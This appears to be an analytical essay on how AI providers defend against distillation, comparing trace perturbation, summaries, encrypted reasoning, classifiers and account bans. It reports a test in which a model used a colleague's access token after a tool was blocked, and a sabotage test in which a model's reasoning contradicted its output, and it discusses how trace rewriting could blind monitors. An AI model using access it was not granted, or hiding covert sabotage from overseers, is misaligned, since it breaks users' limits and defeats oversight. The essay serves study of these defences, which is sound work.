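The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 contains the only report of how covert degradation affected a commercial model. Before Anthropic released its hidden limits on frontier AI development, it tried early versions on deployed instances of Mythos 5. These versions caused repeated reasoning failures and what the company calls apparent distress. The behaviour resembled "answer thrashing", in which a model keeps writing a different answer from the one it intends. Anthropic had described this problem in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

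Anthropic tracked apparent distress through the model's visible behaviour and probes of its internal activity. It found no more in the version it launched than in the model without the safeguard. In interviews, it gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and asked for their views. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 prefers the visible fallback that replaced the hidden version, but still has some reservations.

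The account is less than a page long, gives no figures, and does not specify whether the failures came from changed prompts, steering or fine-tuning. It is unknown whether a model can suffer, and Mythos 5's own outputs included repeated requests that Anthropic not take its reports about itself at face value. Cetoli does not assume models experience anything, but still finds it unseemly to alter a thought while it is being written.

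The reasoning failures matter even to someone who dismisses concerns about model welfare. They show that interfering with a model as it works can make it malfunction visibly, which defeats the purpose of a hidden safeguard, and that a provider can find such problems before launch if it looks for them.

The card contains no comparable test of the model's honesty or general conduct under the hidden limits. Most of the alignment tests used Mythos 5 without the extra safeguards. Anthropic also ran about 440 investigations per model in which another AI tried to get the model to misbehave, with the production misuse classifiers on. Fable 5 appeared less open to misuse than Opus 4.8. However, some requests fell back to Opus 4.8 in more than half of the conversations, so the result describes a combination of the two models. The card's description of these tests mentions misuse classifiers and visible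 fallbacks but not the hidden limits.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers and outside evaluators read reasoning traces to find misconduct that a final answer doesn't show. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 had to submit a code change, found the usual tool blocked for security reasons and came across another employee's access token. In its trace, the model called using the token "ethically questionable" and continued, "Actually, wait. Should I be doing this?" before using it. TARS deletes expressions of doubt first, and PART turns self-talk into plain statements. Either method could have removed the clearest evidence that the model had recognised the problem.

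Altered traces can also distort measurements of honesty. In the sabotage test, the UK AI Security Institute could read the models' full reasoning. When Mythos 5 continued the sabotage and the planted record included reasoning, its own reasoning disagreed with its visible output 69 per cent of the time, which the institute took as a sign of covert behaviour. A rewriter that made the trace match the output would have lowered that figure without making the model more honest.

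Defences can also cause false alarms about changes in the model. Anthropic found Mythos 5's reasoning harder to read than that of earlier models, with more jargon and occasional words in other languages. Antidistillation sampling and the "jargon" steering style can produce similar text. Someone who saw only the altered traces could not tell whether the model had changed or the provider had strengthened its defence.

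A provider that rewrites finished traces can largely avoid these problems by storing the originals. It can run its monitors on them and give evaluators access under confidentiality. Customers who supervise their own agents would still see only the rewritten version and have to trust the provider to report anything alarming in the original. The provider would also need to protect the stored traces, since distillers want them.

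When the provider changes the sampling, the activations or the weights, no unaltered trace exists. The odd text is the reasoning that the model followed to reach its answer. The provider can rerun the prompt with the defence off, but this produces a different trace, which may lead to a different answer. Restoring the original last layer of a DOGe model has the same limitation, because the provider can test the restored model but still has no uncorrupted record of what the altered one did.

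DOGe poses a further problem because it rewards a model for reasoning unusually while answering normally, and monitors treat similar mismatches as a warning sign. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could also build the defence into models before publishing their weights. Anyone who downloaded such a model would have no original reasoning trace or unaltered last layer to compare it with.

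## Hiding reasoning, refusing openly and closing accounts instead

A provider can give distillers less information instead of false information, which avoids disturbing its model or deceiving its customers. It can return a summary of the reasoning, openly refuse requests meant to extract the rest, and close accounts that keep sending them. Anthropic and OpenAI both described such defences in autumn 2026 and published figures on how well they work.

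### What customers see of the reasoning

Providers used to show more of their models' reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, whereas the Claude 4 models returned summaries, according to the Amazon Web Services manual *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Google also used to show Gemini's reasoning but later hid it. Lambert, in Interconnects, thinks Google probably did so for fear of distillation, and recalls that prominent early research on reasoning had relied on Gemini's traces.

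A summary of the earlier train calculation might read, "Found the journey time, corrected an early mistake and divided the distance by the time." This is accurate, and a customer can see from it roughly what the model did. A student trained on it would learn which steps to take, but the summary contains no example of how to carry them out.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the reasoning text that Claude's customers receive is always a summary, and many models return none by default. Customers pay the same whether or not they receive the summary. The full reasoning comes in an encrypted block that only Anthropic can open. The customer's software keeps the block and sends it back with the next message so that Claude can use its earlier reasoning.

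### What a gap of 8.6 points shows

To measure how much summaries leave out, Anthropic trained one student model on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning. It tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems in which a model must change a project's code so that the project's tests pass. Xu Chao reports that the student trained on full reasoning solved 80.4 per cent of the problems and the one trained on summaries solved 71.8 per cent. Chance usually moves such a score by about two points, so the difference is probably real.

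The share of distillation's benefit that the summaries removed depends on the student's score beforehand, which Xu Chao does not report. If the student started at 60 per cent, the summaries removed 42 per cent of the gain, and if it started at 70, they removed 83 per cent. In either case, a student that solves 71.8 per cent of these problems is still a useful programming model.

The experiment also did not compare summaries with corrupted traces. In its designers' tests, antidistillation sampling lowered a student's score by about as much as summaries did, though those tests used different problems and much smaller models. Cleaning the text recovered much of that kind of loss. Cleaning cannot restore steps that a summary never contained, but a distiller can have another model guess them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase of its campaign.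 A student trained on good reconstructions might score higher than 71.8 per cent.

OpenAI made a similar comparison with programming and defensive security tasks. Students trained on exact traces again did better than students trained on summaries, and O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that they were still ahead after a small amount of reinforcement learning. This partly answers the worry that later training erases such differences, but O'Shei gives no scores, and a serious competitor would do much more reinforcement learning.

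### What summaries cost honest customers

A customer who supervises an agent may want to know why it deleted a file. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, patrick (2026) describes looking for Claude's reasoning in the logs that Claude Code saves on the user's computer and finding a 600-character signature but no text. The full reasoning was available only under an enterprise agreement. The post warns developers to learn this before they promise anyone an audit trail.

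O'Shei objects more generally that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise long automated tasks. Reasoning is not always reliable, but it often contains the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, and without it the agent may run longer before anyone stops it. A summary could easily leave out a passage like the one in which Mythos 5 questioned its use of a colleague's access token.

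This disadvantages every customer, not only those whom a classifier flags. But patrick could discover the substitution by reading the manual, despite its indirect wording, whereas a customer who receives a secretly rewritten trace cannot find out that way.

### Keeping the hidden reasoning hidden

Encryption alone does not protect the reasoning, because the model has to be able to read it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* disclosed on 30 September 2026 that someone had been extracting its models' protected reasoning. The earliest activity OpenAI found dated from the first week of July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to make the reasoning reappear, without breaking the encryption, compromising a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations.

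Anthropic's main protection against this is a check on the reasoning that customers send back. Suppose a developer's agent has exchanged ten messages with Claude and then shortens the third one to save space. When the agent resends the conversation, the system checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before each encrypted block of reasoning are unchanged. Every block after the third message fails this check, so the agent gets an error. According to Anthropic's help page, the developer can instead choose to drop those blocks. Claude then answers without them.

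The check started with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 and applies to API accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic also stopped older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. The reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5.5 works only for the organisation that requested it. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe a similar rule for Claude Fable 5.2, whose reasoning works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. A distiller therefore can't collect encrypted blocks through one account and open them through an unrelated one.

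These rules also affect developers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons, and some had to change their software. When a request returns an error, they can see from it what to fix. But Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the system can also leave out a block from a different account if that account is no longer in good standing. The request still succeeds in that case, so a developer who has not read the documentation may not understand why Claude has lost track of its earlier reasoning.

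OpenAI's interface has a similar check, but it drops the affected reasoning automatically. OpenAI also scans what its models send to customers' tools for leaked reasoning. In the company's own test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an automatically written news brief, reports that the success rate for extracting the reasoning behind the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent in a test with six attacking models.

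A distiller can benefit even from a low average success rate, because it can reuse the wordings that work. One laboratory tried 12,000 wordings on Claude. If one in 500 had worked, it would have had about 24 to use on a larger scale. The provider also has to notice the failed attempts and act before the distiller can exploit the successful ones. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, therefore combines training and safeguards with detecting campaigns and acting against accounts.

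### Blocking, charging and closing accounts

Anthropic checks for extraction attempts with the two-stage classifier mentioned earlier. The company says the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. It protects most of Anthropic's main commercial models and, according to Xu Chao, nearly meets the standard of the company's safeguards against biological weapons.

An account that keeps trying to extract reasoning gets tighter usage limits. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, provided that the safeguard involved wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. If a safeguard blocks 99 of a distiller's 100 attempts and Anthropic charges for every attempt, the one success costs as much as 100 requests. An honest developer who sends 100,000 requests might pay for up to 100 that Claude never answered. The sum is small, but paying for Anthropic's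 mistakes is annoying, and the charge gives Anthropic less reason to correct them.

Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts that it linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after a campaign began. Replacements appeared within hours of the bans that it described in February, according to Just Security, a law and policy publication. DoNews reports that OpenAI has closed between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts every week this year, which suggests that distillers keep opening more.

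Closing accounts quickly helps less if each one can collect a lot of output first. Suppose a new account can draw a million tokens an hour and lasts two hours. A network of 20,000 accounts, the size of one that Anthropic found, would still collect 40 billion tokens, twice what Olmo 3 used for the comparable stage of its training. Lower limits for new accounts would reduce this total in proportion, but they would also slow down genuine new customers. In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) said that AI companies have had mixed success in preventing misuse and have to balance prevention against easy access to their products.

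A provider that refuses distillers also loses the money they pay. Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful revenue" by turning away their traffic and admits that doing nothing would have been easier. A provider keeps that revenue if it secretly corrupts replies instead, so it has a financial reason to do so even when it has enough evidence to close the accounts.

### How far to trust the 90 to 99 per cent

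Anthropic estimates that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle. This is a much larger effect than any corruption method has shown, but the two are not directly comparable because Anthropic's figure measures only how much reasoning distillers extract. A distiller who gets no reasoning can still train on answers and summaries, and Anthropic's own experiment suggests that these are quite valuable for training.

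The estimate also depends on Anthropic's ability to recognise extraction. If a distiller evades detection, the reasoning it takes will be missing from the count, and the defences will look more effective than they are. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the result independently. According to the article, Anthropic acknowledges that no highly sophisticated and persistent attacker has yet tried to get around the full set of defences, and that it does not know how long the results will last.

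Even a 99 per cent reduction can leave a distiller with enough reasoning to be useful. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. If the reduction applied evenly to a campaign of that size, the distiller would still get the reasoning from about 1.5 million exchanges. Li, Cao and colleagues raised a student model's mathematics score by almost ten points with about 4,600 traces. Some distillers may also have moved to another provider, a risk Anthropic warned of when it urged other companies to adopt similar defences.

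### What the US agencies recommended

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory that recommends three immediate actions. One is to detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. Signs include subscriptions used far more heavily than normal, new accounts that immediately reach their limits, and individual accounts that send as much traffic as a large company. Another is to share information among model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, since a distiller who spreads requests over several services may look ordinary to each one.

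The remaining recommendation is that companies alter their responses to suspected distillers so that the distillers gain less from them. The altered responses could be false, but they could also contain fewer explanations. The agencies want the changes to be subtle, which implies that the recipient should not notice them and so rules out open refusals and labelled summaries. The advisory is not binding. Xu Chao describes no falsified replies among Anthropic's defences, but a company that secretly used such replies would have little reason to disclose it.

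The agencies also warn that distillers' software automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one, which limits the effect of closing accounts. Sharing information addresses this because several companies can then block the same network at once. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on 9 September, saying they had no factual or legal basis.

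### Comparing the measures and choosing an order

Anthropic adopted visible fallback for all of Fable 5's safeguards after criticism of the hidden one. Fable 5 sent suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8, whose full reasoning had been used to train a student model that reached 80.4 per cent. The weakness of this fallback is that distillers still receive answers from a good teacher and lose only whatever advantage Fable 5 has over Opus 4.8.

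| Measure | Evidence of effect | Cost to honest users | Need for secrecy | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Small students lose accuracy, but cleaning and retries recover much of it | More wrong answers or harder reasoning, often for everyone | High, since a distiller who knows can clean the data | Only in tests of the copy, which the provider seldom has |
| Decoys and wrong answers | Wrong answers barely reduce students' skills; no data on fake tools | False answers for anyone flagged by mistake | Very high | Hardly at all, because the people deceived don't complain |
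| Marks | Students inherit some watermarks, but paraphrasing can remove the trace | Usually small, though the strongest marks reduce accuracy | Only for the key | The test finds nothing in a model known to be a copy |
| Summaries | 8.6 points lower in Anthropic's test | Less insight into what an agent is doing | None | Full reasoning turns up in replies |
| Visible fallback | Unmeasured against distillers | A weaker answer, with a notice | Only for the classifier's details | Distillers reword requests until the notices stop |
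| Bans and limits | With Anthropic's other defences, 90 to 99 per cent less reasoning extracted | Loss of service for customers banned by mistake | Only for the signs that reveal a distiller | The same traffic returns from new accounts |

A provider might start with measures whose failures it can detect. It can stop returning log-probabilities that few customers use, summarise the model's reasoning by default and offer the full text to vetted customers. It can also limit new accounts until they have a history of normal use. These steps don't require the provider to judge whether a particular request comes from a distiller.

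The next measures are checks on returned reasoning and a classifier that either refuses openly or passes the request to a weaker model. Refusing is better when the weaker model is itself worth copying. The provider can close an account once its payment records, network addresses and request patterns all point to a distiller, and then share the details with other companies. If the provider wants a watermark, it should add one early, because it cannot mark replies that a distiller has already collected.

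The provider would alter outputs only for traffic that continues after it has hidden reasoning, refused openly and closed accounts. It could first try edits that keep the final answer correct, and label the reasoning trace as edited. It could then train its own student model on the edited traces to test whether they hinder distillation more than a summary would. Changes that make answers less accurate would come later, and deliberately wrong answers last.
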